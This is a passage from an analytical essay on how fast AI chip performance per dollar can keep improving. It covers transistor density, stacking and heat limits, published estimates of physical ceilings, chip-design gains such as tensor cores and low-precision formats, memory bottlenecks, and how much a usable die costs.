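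This gap could close faster than it did for silicon, because the factories already exist. But imec schedules two-dimensional channels for its A2 node around 2041, and the IRDS projects a 12 nm gate length in both 2031 and 2037. Nvidia usually lags in adopting new nodes, so two-dimensional channels could affect at most one or two generations of AI chips before 2045.

### Density per layer and density per footprint

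When chips are stacked, "density" can mean two things. Density per footprint counts all the transistors above one square millimetre of the package. Density per layer divides that number by the number of separately made layers of silicon. Bonding one logic die on top of another doubles density per footprint but leaves density per layer unchanged.

Density per layer is usually a better guide to price-performance than density per footprint. Two stacked dies need twice the wafer area of one, plus bonding, so a dollar buys no more transistors than before. If chip area is measured by footprint, stacking doubles density but cuts area per dollar by at least half.

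Defective dies can raise the cost further. Suppose 80 per cent of the dies on each of two wafers work. If the factory bonds the wafers before separating the dies, only 64 per cent of the stacks will have two good layers. Testing the dies first and stacking only the good ones avoids this loss, but then the factory has to place each die individually.

Making a CFET on one wafer is more economical because the factory patterns both transistors together and does not pay for a second wafer, though it needs extra steps to insulate and connect them. Transistors become cheaper if the cost of a finished wafer rises by less than density. With the simulated accelerator's 1.33x density gain, a CFET wafer could cost up to 33 per cent more before the saving disappeared, but the limit would be just 15 per cent with the four-tier design's 1.15x gain. New tools will use up some of that margin, and imec says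 the size of the investment has always made the industry reluctant to switch transistor designs.

Flash memory, which stores data in phones and solid-state drives, shows how stacking can lower costs. Its manufacturers deposit a hundred or more layers, then etch through all of them at once, so a single patterning step makes many layers of cells. Logic is harder to stack this way, Jin and colleagues explain, because it needs two kinds of transistor with irregular connections to each, tolerates few defects and produces more heat. A memory, by contrast, is a regular array whose cells share wires, and it can work around faulty cells.

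SRAM is regular enough to benefit more, and in the four-tier study its cells shrank by 31 per cent. imec also proposes putting different parts of a chip on separate layers, an approach it calls CMOS 2.0. Its *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* presents this as one option for A7. Only dense logic would use the newest and most expensive node, while cache and input-output circuits would use cheaper ones. The expensive layer would then gain the full logic density rather than the lower density of a mixed chip. This could save money despite using more silicon in total, if the cheaper layers and the bonding cost less than the advanced silicon they replace.

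### Why heat limits the value of density

The energy a circuit uses per switch is roughly proportional to its capacitance times the square of the voltage. In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed that engineers could reduce a transistor's dimensions and voltage together. Reducing both to 0.7 times their previous values also reduces capacitance to 0.7 times, so the energy per switch falls to 0.7 × 0.7² ≈ 0.34 of what it was. Twice as many transistors then fit into the same area, and each can switch 1.4 times as fast, yet the area gives off about the same heat. *The Incredible Shrinking Transistor* dates the era of this kind of scaling from 1965 to 2005.

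It ended because voltage stopped falling. A transistor never turns off completely, and at room temperature even an ideal one needs 60 millivolts to change its current tenfold. Lowering its turn-on voltage by 60 millivolts therefore makes it leak ten times as much current when off. The IRDS projects that supply voltage will fall only from 0.65 to 0.6 volts between 2025 and 2037, which would reduce switching energy by 15 per cent.

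Wires are the other obstacle. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, found that the capacitance of a given length of wire had stayed about the same since 2007. A wire therefore uses less energy only if it gets shorter or runs at a lower voltage. By their figures, one 16-bit operation takes about 150 femtojoules, while sending one bit across the chip takes 600. Fetching a 16-bit number from external memory uses as much energy as about 500 operations.

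If density doubles but each transistor uses only 30 per cent less energy, running them all at the same speed as before produces 40 per cent more heat per mm². The chip then needs better cooling, a lower clock speed or some circuits left idle, known as "dark silicon".

Nvidia's recent chips suggest that heat already matters. The H100 uses 700 watts, or 0.86 watts per mm² of logic silicon. Nvidia rates the GB300 at up to 1,400 watts, or 0.88 watts per mm². Both chips' power figures include the memory. Between the two chips, 16-bit speed per mm² rose 29 per cent and 16-bit operations per joule rose 26 per cent. With heat per area nearly constant, speed per area could rise only about as fast as energy efficiency, which improved by roughly 8 per cent a year.

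CFETs could make this problem worse. In the simulated accelerator, moving to CFETs at the same voltage raised power density from 70 to 162 watts per cm², almost twice the average for the H100. Benkhelifa and colleagues show that designers can instead use the faster layout to save power. At 0.7 GHz, the CFET version needed only 0.56 volts and gave off 55 watts per cm², compared with 148 for the nanosheet version at 1 volt.

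That comparison overstates the advantage of CFETs, because the nanosheet version had already reached 0.68 GHz at 0.8 volts, with a power density of 70 watts per cm². Compared with the nanosheet version at this more sensible setting, the CFET version uses about 40 per cent less power. Extra density therefore keeps some value on a hot chip, because a designer can use more transistors at a lower voltage to do the same computation with less energy.

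But the buyer then pays for transistors that run below their top speed. If cooling and energy per operation stay the same, doubling density does not increase speed per mm². Better cooling would help, and imec expects to combine it with more efficient power delivery. Tom's Hardware warns that stacking will raise thermal resistance and make local hotspots a bigger problem.

### Three estimates of the physical limits

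Three forecasts from 2021 to 2023 estimate how much further chips could improve. They estimate limits on different quantities, and newer chips already provide evidence on some of their assumptions.

In Epoch AI's 2022 model of GPU performance, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu extended the historical trends in transistor size and number of cores until each reached a limit. For transistor size, they sampled the limit from a distribution mostly between 0.7 and 3 nm. The number of cores could grow until each core had about as few transistors as in any earlier design. Across 1,000 simulations, the median dates for reaching the two limits were 2030 and 2033. Projected speed on 32-bit numbers, without tensor cores, levelled off at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s between 2027 and 2035.

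The GB200 does 0.9 × 10^14, just short of the bottom of the range. This is weak evidence for the model, because Nvidia has been giving more of the chip to tensor cores instead. The model also used the name of the process node as a stand-in for transistor size. On imec's roadmap, the "0.7 nm" node arrives in 2033 with gates still 42 nm apart, and the node names continue down to 0.2 nm. The atomic limit is therefore little help in predicting when density will stop rising.

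In 2021 the forum writer Veedrac argued, according to Epoch AI's summary, that transistor density could probably rise another 20- to 100-fold, depending on whether dies could be stacked with little overhead for wiring and power. The lower figure comes from comparing GPUs of the time, which had about 50 million transistors per mm², with an IRDS forecast of about a billion per mm² in 2028.

That date now looks far too early. The GB300 has 130 million transistors per mm², and moving to A16 would raise this to only about 200 million by 2028. Finished chips are always less dense than the best logic cells, but this explains only part of a fivefold shortfall. Veedrac also cited flash memory as a sign that very tall logic stacks might be possible. The four-tier results are evidence against this, though they do not rule it out for a different kind of switch.

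Ho and colleagues estimated a limit on energy. They added the energy of switching transistors to that of charging wires, using the formula:

wire energy per operation = capacitance per metre × average wire length × number of wires × voltage²

They chose a range for each term, such as 0.1 to 0.6 volts for voltage, and sampled values at random. The central result was 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of a factor of five. Assuming that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, they concluded that chips could become about 207 times as efficient as the H100. The GB300 has since achieved some of that gain, leaving room for about a 160-fold improvement. The limit applies to ordinary chips, in which each switch turns its stored energy into heat, but not to "reversible" designs, which would recover that energy.

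Much of this headroom depends on changes that no roadmap includes. The IRDS edition they used projected a supply voltage of 0.6 volts and a gate pitch of 38 nm in 2037, with no fall in wire capacitance. With those values and a mid-range 300 wires per operation, their formula gives 2.4 × 10^14 4-bit operations per joule. After the same conversion to 16 bits, that is only about 8.5 times the GB300's efficiency.

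The table converts what remains of each ceiling into annual growth over twenty years.

| Estimate | Quantity | Gain left | Growth over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (2022) | 32-bit speed per GPU | 1.1x to 11x | 1.01x to 1.13x |
| Veedrac, low | Transistor density | 7.7x | 1.11x |
| Veedrac, high | Transistor density | 38x | 1.20x |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 16-bit operations per joule | 160x | 1.29x |
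| Ho and colleagues, with roadmap values | 16-bit operations per joule | 8.5x | 1.11x |

None of these ceilings prevents density from growing 1.1x a year until 2045. Growth of 1.2x a year, Dean's upper figure, would require the full increase in Veedrac's higher estimate, including stacking. Part of that increase would be in density per footprint, so transistors would not become cheaper in the same proportion.

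Energy use also limits how much cheaper chips can lower the cost of computation. Ho and colleagues calculated that running a $30,000 H100 for five years costs about $3,000 in electricity, a tenth of its price. A 1.4x annual fall in the purchase cost of computation would compound to about 840-fold over twenty years. If energy per operation fell only 8.5-fold in that time, electricity would cost about ten times as much as the chip, and further cuts in the chip's price would barely reduce the buyer's total cost.

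### Does density growth depend on rising research budgets?

Todd's objection was that rising research spending paid for past density growth, which could nearly stop if that spending levelled off.

The best-known evidence for the first half of his argument comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020), which found that keeping Moore's law going took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chip density kept doubling about every two years, a continuous growth rate of roughly 35 per cent a year, while research productivity fell by about 7 per cent a year.

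The second half does not follow. In the model Bloom and colleagues use, the rate of progress is proportional to research effort but falls as technology advances. If effort stays constant, the total gain after *t* years is:

(1 + β × g × t)^(1/β)

Here *g* is the initial growth rate and β measures how quickly further progress gets harder. Research must grow β times as fast as density to keep density growth steady, so their figures imply a β of about 0.2 (7 ÷ 35).

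Recent research budgets suggest a higher β. TSMC's annual reports show that its research spending rose from $3.0 billion in 2019 to $6.4 billion in 2024, or about 16 per cent a year. ASML's rose at a similar pace, from €2.0 billion to €4.3 billion. Density on TSMC's nodes grew only 7 or 8 per cent a year, which implies a β of about 2. This is probably too high, because the budgets include inflation and also pay for packaging, power savings and extra versions of each node. The table starts from TSMC's current density growth of 1.07x a year and gives the total gain over twenty years, with the average annual factor in brackets.

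| Research spending | β = 0.2 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Grows fast enough to keep density growth at 1.07x | 3.9x (1.07x) | 3.9x (1.07x) |
| Stays at today's level | 3.3x (1.06x) | 1.9x (1.03x) |
| Doubles at once, then stays level | 8.7x (1.11x) | 2.5x (1.05x) |

A plateau therefore slows progress without stopping it. Growth falls slightly using Bloom's long-run figure and by about half using the recent figures. The last row is optimistic because doubling a budget rarely doubles the results immediately.

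Experience curves give a similar answer. They assume that a technology improves by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If chip output has been growing 1.3x a year, all past production equals a little over four years of current output. Over the next twenty years, cumulative production would double 7.6 more times if that growth continued, but only 2.5 times if output stayed constant, which would slow progress to about a third of its former pace. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy et al., 2013) tested such curves on 62 technologies. The curves predicted costs slightly better than a simple trend over time, but production usually grew exponentially, so the data could hardly separate the two explanations. Nesov doubts that experience has been a major factor in recent chip progress.

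Todd suggested that phones and other devices might keep research going. In 2024, smartphones brought in about 35 per cent of TSMC's $90 billion revenue, or $31 billion. TSMC's total revenue in 2019 was about $35 billion. Phones alone could therefore support a research programme nearly as large as TSMC's in 2019, but less than half the size of its 2024 programme. Phone revenue would do more to sustain research after a collapse in AI spending than to keep it growing. If AI spending only levelled off, AI chips would still help fund research.

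Nesov also replies that the effects of the AI boom have yet to arrive. TSMC takes five to seven years to develop a node, and CFETs may take eight, so research funded in 2028 by rising AI sales would reach chips between about 2033 and 2036, around the time imec expects its A7 and A5 nodes. If AI spending levelled off around 2030, that would mainly affect density in the nodes after those.

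## Chip design: more computation per transistor

Nvidia's flagship chips do about ten times as many 16-bit operations per transistor as they did in 2016, but almost all of that gain came in two jumps, and there has been none since 2022. The five main ways to get more FLOP/s from the same transistors are to share each instruction among more operations, shorten the numbers, skip zeros, run the clock faster and give arithmetic more of the die. Most of these gains can happen only once. At constant precision, FLOP/s per transistor will probably grow about 1.06x a year until 2045, less than Dean's 1.1x.

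### One instruction, many operations

Before a processor can calculate anything, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and collect the numbers it applies to. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, 2023) puts this overhead at about 30 picojoules per instruction on an old 45 nm process. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers and adding the result to a third takes only 1.5 picojoules. A GPU that does one such multiply-add per instruction therefore spends about twenty times as much energy on overhead as on arithmetic.

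Nvidia's solution was to make each instruction do more arithmetic. A tensor core instruction multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices and adds the result to another matrix, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. The table uses Dally's energy figures.

| Instruction | Operations | Arithmetic (pJ) | Overhead (pJ) | Total per operation (pJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply and add | 2 | 1.5 | 30 | 15.8 |
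| Four multiplications, summed | 8 | 6 | 30 | 4.5 |
| 4 × 4 matrix multiplication | 128 | 110 | 30 | 1.1 |

Energy per operation falls by a factor of 14 because there is less overhead, although the arithmetic itself uses no less energy. Little more can be gained this way. In a talk in Singapore for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, Dally (2026) put the overhead in current GPUs at about 11 per cent, so removing it completely would save only about a tenth of the energy.

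Matrix units also save space. According to Epoch AI's data, the V100 does 31 trillion 16-bit operations per second on its ordinary circuits and 120 trillion on its matrix units, called tensor cores, a fourfold difference on the same die. On the H100, the difference is more than sevenfold.

Larger matrices also reduce data movement per operation. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes about 2*n*³ operations on 2*n*² input numbers, so the chip can use each number about *n* times after fetching it once. Google's first TPU increased this reuse with a large systolic array, a grid of multipliers that pass numbers directly to their neighbours. *GenAI for Systems* (2026), a survey of AI in system design, credits that layout with large gains in speed and energy efficiency over the CPUs and GPUs of the time. However, smaller matrices leave part of a very large array idle.

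### Shorter numbers

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its scale and a significand that holds its digits. A multiplier combines every bit of one significand with every bit of the other, much as in long multiplication, so its area grows roughly with the square of the number of significand bits. A 32-bit number (FP32) has 24 significand bits and a 16-bit number (FP16) has 11, so the FP32 multiplier should be (24 ÷ 11)² ≈ 4.8 times as large. Dally's figures for a 45 nm process are 7,700 µm² for FP32 and 1,640 µm² for FP16, a ratio of 4.7.

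By the same rule, a multiplier for 4-bit numbers (FP4), which have only two significand bits, should be about 30 times smaller than one for FP16. But the GB300 does only six times as many operations per second on 4-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, because the other circuits do not shrink as quickly. Tensor cores usually add up 16-bit products at 32-bit precision to avoid rounding errors, and in Dally's table a 32-bit adder covers 4,184 µm², about 2.5 times as much as the 16-bit multiplier. Removing the multiplier entirely would reduce their combined area by only 28 per cent. The wires and registers that deliver the numbers shrink only in proportion to the numbers' length in bits.

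This is why halving the length of the numbers usually doubles a chip's peak speed instead of quadrupling it. It also suggests that formats below 4 bits will bring smaller savings in arithmetic, because the multipliers are already tiny. Most of the remaining benefit would come from storing and moving fewer bits.

Dally also proposes logarithmic numbers, which store only an exponent with a fractional part. Multiplying them is easy, because the chip only has to add their exponents. In one 4-bit version, rounding changes a value by at most 9 per cent, against 13 per cent for a similar floating-point format and 33 per cent for integers. But adding logarithmic numbers is hard, because the chip has to convert them first. Nvidia has a way to postpone part of the conversion until the chip has summed thousands of products. Dally admits that floating-point numbers are almost as good and much more familiar,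 which is why logarithmic numbers have not caught on.

### Training and running models at four bits

Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so a 4-bit format has to place them carefully. Nvidia's format, NVFP4, gives every group of 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scale factor, which raises the storage needed to 4.5 bits per number. Small groups help because one unusually large number reduces the precision of only 15 others. Nvidia also clips extreme values, which makes the few large numbers less accurate but leaves more of the 16 values for the many small ones. Dally says that choosing the clipping point well makes 4 bits almost as accurate as 6.

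Low precision is harder to use for training than for running a finished model, because small errors can build up over trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model at 4 bits on 10 trillion tokens and compared it with the same model trained at 8 bits. The 4-bit model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, was less than 1 per cent higher for most of the run and slightly over 1.5 per cent higher at the end. The two models scored about the same on practical tests.

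*What Matters for NVFP4 Training* (2026), an independent comparison of training recipes, tested models of 8 billion and 30 billion parameters on up to 1 trillion tokens. Its best recipe came closer to 16-bit training than any earlier 4-bit result at that scale. But the models still needed some layers at higher precision to recover their accuracy.

Those layers slow training considerably. A GB300 runs 4-bit operations six times as fast as 16-bit ones. If a tenth of the operations stay at 16 bits and the rest run at 4 bits, the total time falls to 0.1 + 0.9 ÷ 6 = 0.25 of the original, so training speeds up fourfold instead of sixfold.

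Dally expects Nvidia to go "quite a bit less than four bits" and hints that upcoming GPUs will do so. He points out that compression can store numbers in less than one bit each on average. This would help with moving data, but the chip would still have to expand the numbers before multiplying them. Going from 16 to 4 bits halved the length of the numbers twice, and two more halvings would bring it to a single bit. Dally expects the steps after FP4 to be harder than the move from FP32 to FP16.

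### Skipping zeros

Many weights in a trained neural network (the numbers it learns) are close to zero and contribute little. About a decade ago, Dally and a colleague showed that they could remove most of a network's connections without losing accuracy. Dally then spent four or five years looking for hardware that could take advantage of this. This was difficult because zeros appear in irregular places, and matrix units work best when numbers arrive in a regular pattern. One prototype multiplied all the non-zero numbers together and sorted out the results afterwards, which Dally now considers almost exactly the wrong approach.

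Structured sparsity puts the zeros in a regular pattern. The developer sets at least two of every four neighbouring weights to zero and retrains the model so the remaining weights compensate. The chip stores only the non-zero weights and their positions, and picks out the matching inputs. Nvidia has supported this since the A100, and it doubles the quoted peak speed. Keeping only one weight in four would double it again but would probably harm accuracy more. Dally also hopes to skip zeros in the intermediate results that pass between layers.

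### Clock speed and the share of the die

Raising a chip's clock speed makes it faster but also hotter. Nvidia's research group built a small 5 nm accelerator that runs at 152 MHz on 0.46 volts and almost 12 times as fast, at 1,760 MHz, on 1.05 volts. Because switching energy grows roughly with the square of the voltage, each operation at the higher speed takes about five times as much energy, so the chip would use about 60 times as much power. Flagship GPUs already run close to their heat limits, which leaves little room for faster clocks unless cooling or energy efficiency improves.

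Giving arithmetic more of the die is more promising. A 16-bit multiplier and 32-bit adder together contain roughly 29,000 transistors, based on Dally's areas and an assumed 5 million transistors per mm² at 45 nm. An H100 running at about 1.8 GHz needs about 275,000 such pairs to reach its peak 16-bit speed, which would use about 8 billion of its 80 billion transistors. The rest of the chip includes caches, registers, control circuits, external links and units for other kinds of arithmetic. This very rough estimate suggests that filling the whole chip with multipliers and adders would raise design efficiency at constant precision by at most about tenfold, and a usable chip also needs most of the other parts.

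Davies and Sankaralingam's *Defying Moore* estimates the gain from a leaner design by simulating Galileo, an AI chip without the large register files and 64-bit arithmetic of a GPU. One version matches the A100's peak 8-bit speed with 59 per cent of its area, even though its 12 nm transistors take up 2.5 times as much space as the A100's 7 nm ones. This gives it about 4.2 times as much peak speed per transistor. However, the simulation assumes a clock of 2.4 GHz, compared with 1.4 GHz for the A100. At equal clock speeds, the gain is about 2.5x, and a real chip might achieve less.

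Designers can also move functions off the main die. Nvidia's Rubin generation appears to do this by placing input and output circuits on separate dies. The main die then does more arithmetic per transistor, but the buyer still pays for the other silicon.

### Dally's thousandfold gain

In his 2023 keynote, Dally calculated that Nvidia's chips had become about 1,000 times as fast at running AI models in ten years. He compared the K20X of 2012, at 3.94 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers, with the H100, at 4,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers with sparsity. In *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024), he extended the comparison to Blackwell, which reaches 20,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers.

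| Source of the gain | To H100, 10 years | To Blackwell, 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16x | 32x |
| Complex instructions | 12.5x | 12.5x |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5x | 3x |
| Sparsity | 2x | 2x |
| Second die | – | 2x |
| Product | 1,000x | 4,800x |

On a log scale, manufacturing accounts for 13 per cent of the gain up to the H100. Dean, in contrast, estimates that transistor density accounts for about 70 per cent of the growth in speed per area.

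Dean's and Dally's estimates differ much less when they measure the same thing. Dean measures speed per area, holding precision and sparsity constant. Removing the gains from number formats, sparsity and the second die from Dally's longer comparison leaves 12.5 × 3 = 37.5x over twelve years, or 1.35x a year, which matches Dean's figure. The per-area rate in Dally's comparison is actually a little lower, because individual dies also grew.

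Dally attributes most of that 1.35x to design (1.23x a year, against 1.10x for manufacturing), while Dean attributes most of it to density (1.25x, against 1.1x for design). They differ because Dally measures manufacturing progress by performance per watt, while Dean counts transistors. Dally says the spacing of the metal wires shrank slightly less than threefold from 28 nm to 4 nm. If everything else had shrunk in proportion, density would have risen almost ninefold, or 1.2x a year. Design would then account for the remaining 4.2x, or 1.13x a year, which is close to Dean's split.

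Dean's method suits the identity used here because it divides speed by the number of transistors. Dally's shows why extra transistors were not enough: Nvidia needed a denser process to fit so many multipliers, but it also needed matrix instructions to keep most of the energy from going into overhead. Number formats, instructions and sparsity together supplied a factor of 400 in the 1,000-fold gain, and few of those improvements can be repeated. So although Dally's figures are good evidence of what designers achieved, they are a poor basis for a long-run growth rate.

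### The accelerator wall

Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, tried to measure how much specialised chips owe to good design and how much to better transistors. They built a model from the datasheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs. It predicts a chip's potential speed and energy efficiency from its process node, size, clock and power limit. Dividing the measured gain by the predicted gain gives what they call the chip specialisation return:

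specialisation return = total gain ÷ gain expected from better transistors and larger chips

They applied this to four kinds of chip. Bitcoin-mining chips had become 510 times as fast per unit of area, but better transistors accounted for a factor of 307 and better design for only 1.7. The fastest video decoders were 64 times as fast as the oldest, yet their specialisation return had fallen. GPUs ran video games at four to six times the frame rate after six years, with specialisation returns between 0.95x and 1.44x in the five tests plotted.

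Neural networks were the exception, with Fuchs and Wentzlaff finding returns of up to 6x within a few years on FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user can rearrange. They attributed this to the field being new and expected the gains to level off. Assuming transistors would stop improving at 5 nm, they projected that these chips could become only another 2.1 to 3.4 times as fast.

That limit has little bearing on today's GPUs, because manufacturing did not stop at 5 nm and Nvidia could also build larger chips and use numbers with fewer bits. But 16-bit speed per transistor only about doubled from the V100 to the GB300, which fits the general pattern Fuchs and Wentzlaff described quite well. A new kind of hardware, such as the tensor core, brings a large jump, and later progress depends mostly on having more transistors.

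An article for SIGARCH, a society of computer architects, gives a simple reason for this. There are only so many good ways to fit a fixed calculation onto a fixed number of transistors, and designers cannot use the same improvement twice. The argument's weak point is that AI calculations are not fixed. New kinds of model may create opportunities for new hardware, although they also make old hardware less suitable.

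### Why peak speed can rise without useful speed

A chip can calculate only as fast as data arrives. Engineers describe this with the roofline model:

attainable speed = the smaller of (peak speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

When a language model generates text, the chip has to read all the model's weights for each new token. For a single user, it uses each weight for just one multiplication and one addition. With 4-bit weights, that is four operations per byte. The GB300 reads 8 terabytes per second, so it can do 32 trillion operations per second, about 0.2 per cent of its 4-bit peak.

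Serving many users at once helps because the chip can read each weight once and use it for all of them. The table shows how many simultaneous users each chip needs to reach peak speed, counting only the weights and using the chip's shortest number format.

| Chip | Format | Operations per byte needed | Users needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 16-bit | 26 | 26 |
| H100 | 8-bit | 590 | 290 |
| GB300 | 4-bit | 1,900 | 470 |

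Serving many users at once does not completely solve the problem, because the chip also has to read a separate record of each user's conversation. Processing a long prompt is much easier, since the chip can work on thousands of tokens at once. Doubling a chip's peak speed therefore makes prompt processing much faster but may not speed up text generation at all.

*Defying Moore* estimates how much this matters when only the manufacturing process improves. For language models, it assumes that arithmetic limits 64 per cent of the running time, memory bandwidth 26 per cent and delays 10 per cent. Moving from 12 nm to 3 nm makes arithmetic 14.5 times as fast and reduces the delays by a factor of about 2.6, while bandwidth stays the same. The overall gain is:

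1 ÷ (0.64 ÷ 14.5 + 0.26 ÷ 1 + 0.10 ÷ 2.6) ≈ 2.9

A fourteenfold rise in peak speed thus makes the model run less than three times as fast. Faster memory would raise the overall gain, but memory speed has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed for years. In slides from a 2026 talk at Stanford, the computer architect John Hennessy called FLOPS the easiest feature to keep scaling and predicted that the gap with memory would widen.

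Useful speed can also rise while peak speed stays the same. Dally says better software made the H100 2.5 to 3 times as fast on standard tests within six months. These gains eventually run out because no program can exceed the chip's peak speed. *How to keep pushing ML accelerator performance* (2025) warns that the usual ways to speed up a chip can work against one another. For example, sparsity removes multiplications but can make it harder to reuse data.

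### Chips for narrower jobs

One way around the memory problem is to keep the model on the chip. Dally estimates that reading a 32-bit number takes about 640 picojoules from external memory, 50 from a large on-chip memory and 5 from a small one next to the arithmetic. Groq's inference chips use on-chip SRAM instead of HBM and can move 150 terabytes per second, almost 19 times as much as the GB300. Nvidia agreed to pay $20 billion to license Groq's technology, which suggests it takes this approach seriously.

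Chips that keep model weights in SRAM are limited by its capacity. At N2's SRAM density of 38.1 megabits per mm², an 800 mm² die made entirely of SRAM would hold 3.8 gigabytes. A model with a trillion 4-bit weights takes up 500 gigabytes, so it would need more than 130 such dies, not counting any arithmetic circuits. Newer nodes will not help much, because SRAM cells have barely shrunk since 2020. These chips can generate text very quickly, but they have fewer peak FLOP/s per transistor than GPUs because they use so many transistors for memory.

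Cerebras makes a single processor from a whole wafer, which gives it far more on-chip memory and avoids slow links between dies. *Characterizing Performance Tradeoffs in Heterogeneous GPU-Wafer-Scale Accelerator Systems* (2026) argues that no single design suits all AI work, and it studies how wafer-scale processors and GPUs could share the work. Nvidia has already planned different chips for reading prompts and generating text. Dividing the work this way can increase useful speed without raising either chip's peak speed.

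The start-up Taalas is pursuing the most extreme approach, which is to wire a particular model directly into silicon. If a weight never changes, the chip does not need to fetch it from memory, and a circuit that always multiplies by the same number can be much simpler than a general multiplier. The savings could be very large, but the chip becomes obsolete along with the model.

*Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) argues that specialisation is worthwhile only while the calculation it targets remains a large and stable share of the work. Matrix multiplication has met that condition for over a decade, but individual models rarely do. Dally gives the example of the model DeepSeek V3, whose new form of attention (the step that relates tokens to one another) reduced the arithmetic required. A chip built around the older form could not have benefited. Chips typically take about 18 months to design,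 so a model wired into one may be out of date when the chip arrives. Wiring in a model is better suited to cheap, stable tasks than to training new models.

### AI-assisted chip design

Designing a new GPU takes about 3,000 person-years, according to Dally, so automation could save a lot of time. He said at a 2026 conference that adapting Nvidia's library of standard cells to a new process used to take eight people about ten months. An AI tool called NVCell now does it overnight on one GPU, and its cells match or beat human designs on size, power and speed.

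AI is also starting to work on the overall architecture. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that proposes new mechanisms and builds the tools to test them. Implementing a mechanism so that it could be tested took minutes instead of months. The paper argues that architecture now offers larger returns than manufacturing, and that designers could explore many more options on older, cheaper nodes.

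Faster design lets companies bring improvements to market sooner and makes specialised chips affordable for smaller markets. But it does not change how many transistors a multiplier needs or how much energy it takes to move a number across the chip. If a threefold gain remains, a faster design process might deliver it by 2032 instead of 2045, and growth would then slow. AI could raise long-run growth only by finding designs engineers would otherwise have missed. That is quite possible, but smaller standard cells and quicker tests are weak evidence for it.

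### A range for 2045

Dally expects better sparsity, number formats and data movement to make hardware about ten times as efficient as in 2024. That would be 1.12x a year through 2045, though the forecast is for energy efficiency and includes gains that a constant-precision measure leaves out. NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law* reports his view that every new processor needs fresh ideas, which makes steady growth harder to count on than when it came mostly from smaller transistors.

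The table gives a rough judgement of the remaining gains in peak speed per transistor from 2025 to 2045. It leaves out sparsity, as Dean does.

| Source of the gain | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less instruction overhead | 1.05x | 1.1x | 1.1x |
| More of the die for arithmetic | 1.3x | 2x | 3x |
| Faster clock | 1x | 1.1x | 1.3x |
| Better arithmetic circuits | 1.1x | 1.3x | 1.7x |
| Total at constant precision | 1.5x | 3.1x | 7.3x |
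| Annual growth at constant precision | 1.02x | 1.06x | 1.10x |
| Shorter formats than 4 bits | 1x | 2x | 4x |
| Annual growth including formats | 1.02x | 1.10x | 1.18x |

Cutting instruction overhead and giving more of the die to arithmetic can bring only limited gains, because overhead can't fall below zero and arithmetic can't take up more than the whole die. Faster clocks and better circuits could bring small gains with each generation, but heat limits clock speed, and engineers have already been improving adders and multipliers for decades. The high case would use most of the tenfold headroom estimated for the H100, so it requires both a much leaner chip and better circuits.

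Dean's figure of 1.1x a year would mean a 6.7-fold gain over twenty years, near the top of the constant-precision range. He expects speed per area to grow about 1.25x a year until 2045 and density to grow 1.1x to 1.2x a year, which implies design gains of 1.04x to 1.14x a year. The middle estimate of 1.06x is within that range, but over twenty years it compounds to less than half as much as 1.1x.

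Shorter number formats could make up the difference for buyers whose models work well at 2 bits. The middle case would then reach 1.10x a year, but half of its sixfold gain would come from a single change of format.

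## What a square millimetre of silicon costs

Each new node has cost more per square millimetre of silicon than the one before. The price of a leading-edge wafer has risen about 14 per cent a year since 2004. Density grew faster than that until about 2020, so transistors became cheaper. Since then, price and density have grown at roughly the same pace, and transistors may cost more on TSMC's newest nodes.

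### From wafer to working die

A foundry normally charges by the wafer, so the cost of a die depends on how many good ones each wafer contains. Rectangular dies do not fit neatly into a circle, and the outer 3 mm of the wafer is unusable. A common approximation is:

dies per wafer = π × (d ÷ 2)² ÷ A − π × d ÷ √(2 × A)

Here *d* is the usable diameter and *A* the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's usable area by the die's, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For the H100's 814 mm² die and a usable diameter of 294 mm, this gives 83 − 23 = 60 dies.

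Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* puts the median price of a 4 nm wafer, the kind Nvidia uses for the H100 and Blackwell, at $18,500. At 60 dies per wafer, each die costs about $308. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Will Reportedly Charge $20,000 Per 3nm Wafer* calculates that an N5 wafer holds about 90 of a smaller Nvidia die, which measures 608 mm², at $178 each.

Neither figure allows for faulty dies. If defects land on the wafer independently and at random, the share of dies without any is:

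yield = e^(−A × D)

*D* is the number of defects per cm², and *A* is now in cm². *Apple-TSMC* (Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues, 2026) puts the yield of a 150 mm² die on TSMC's N3 node at over 80 per cent, which implies fewer than 0.15 defects per cm². The 4 nm process is older and probably has fewer defects. At 0.1 defects per cm², 44 per cent of H100-sized dies would be flawless, and each flawless die would cost about $700. Defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies flawless. Murphy's formula, a common alternative that allows for clustering, gives 47 per cent.

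Nvidia can sell H100 dies that have some defects. Each die has 144 identical processing cores, and the fastest version uses only 132 of them, so up to 12 can be faulty. If the cores cover 60 per cent of the die and a defect anywhere else ruins it, yield depends on only 40 per cent of the area and rises to e^(−0.4 × 0.814) = 72 per cent. This is within the range of 50 to 85 per cent that Epoch AI considers typical of advanced nodes.

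A usable die then costs about $430, or $0.52 per mm². The wafer costs $0.26 per mm², so edge losses and defects double the cost of usable silicon. Two such dies, as in a Blackwell GPU, cost about $850, close to the $1,000 assumed in the earlier illustration of area per dollar.

### Wafer prices by node

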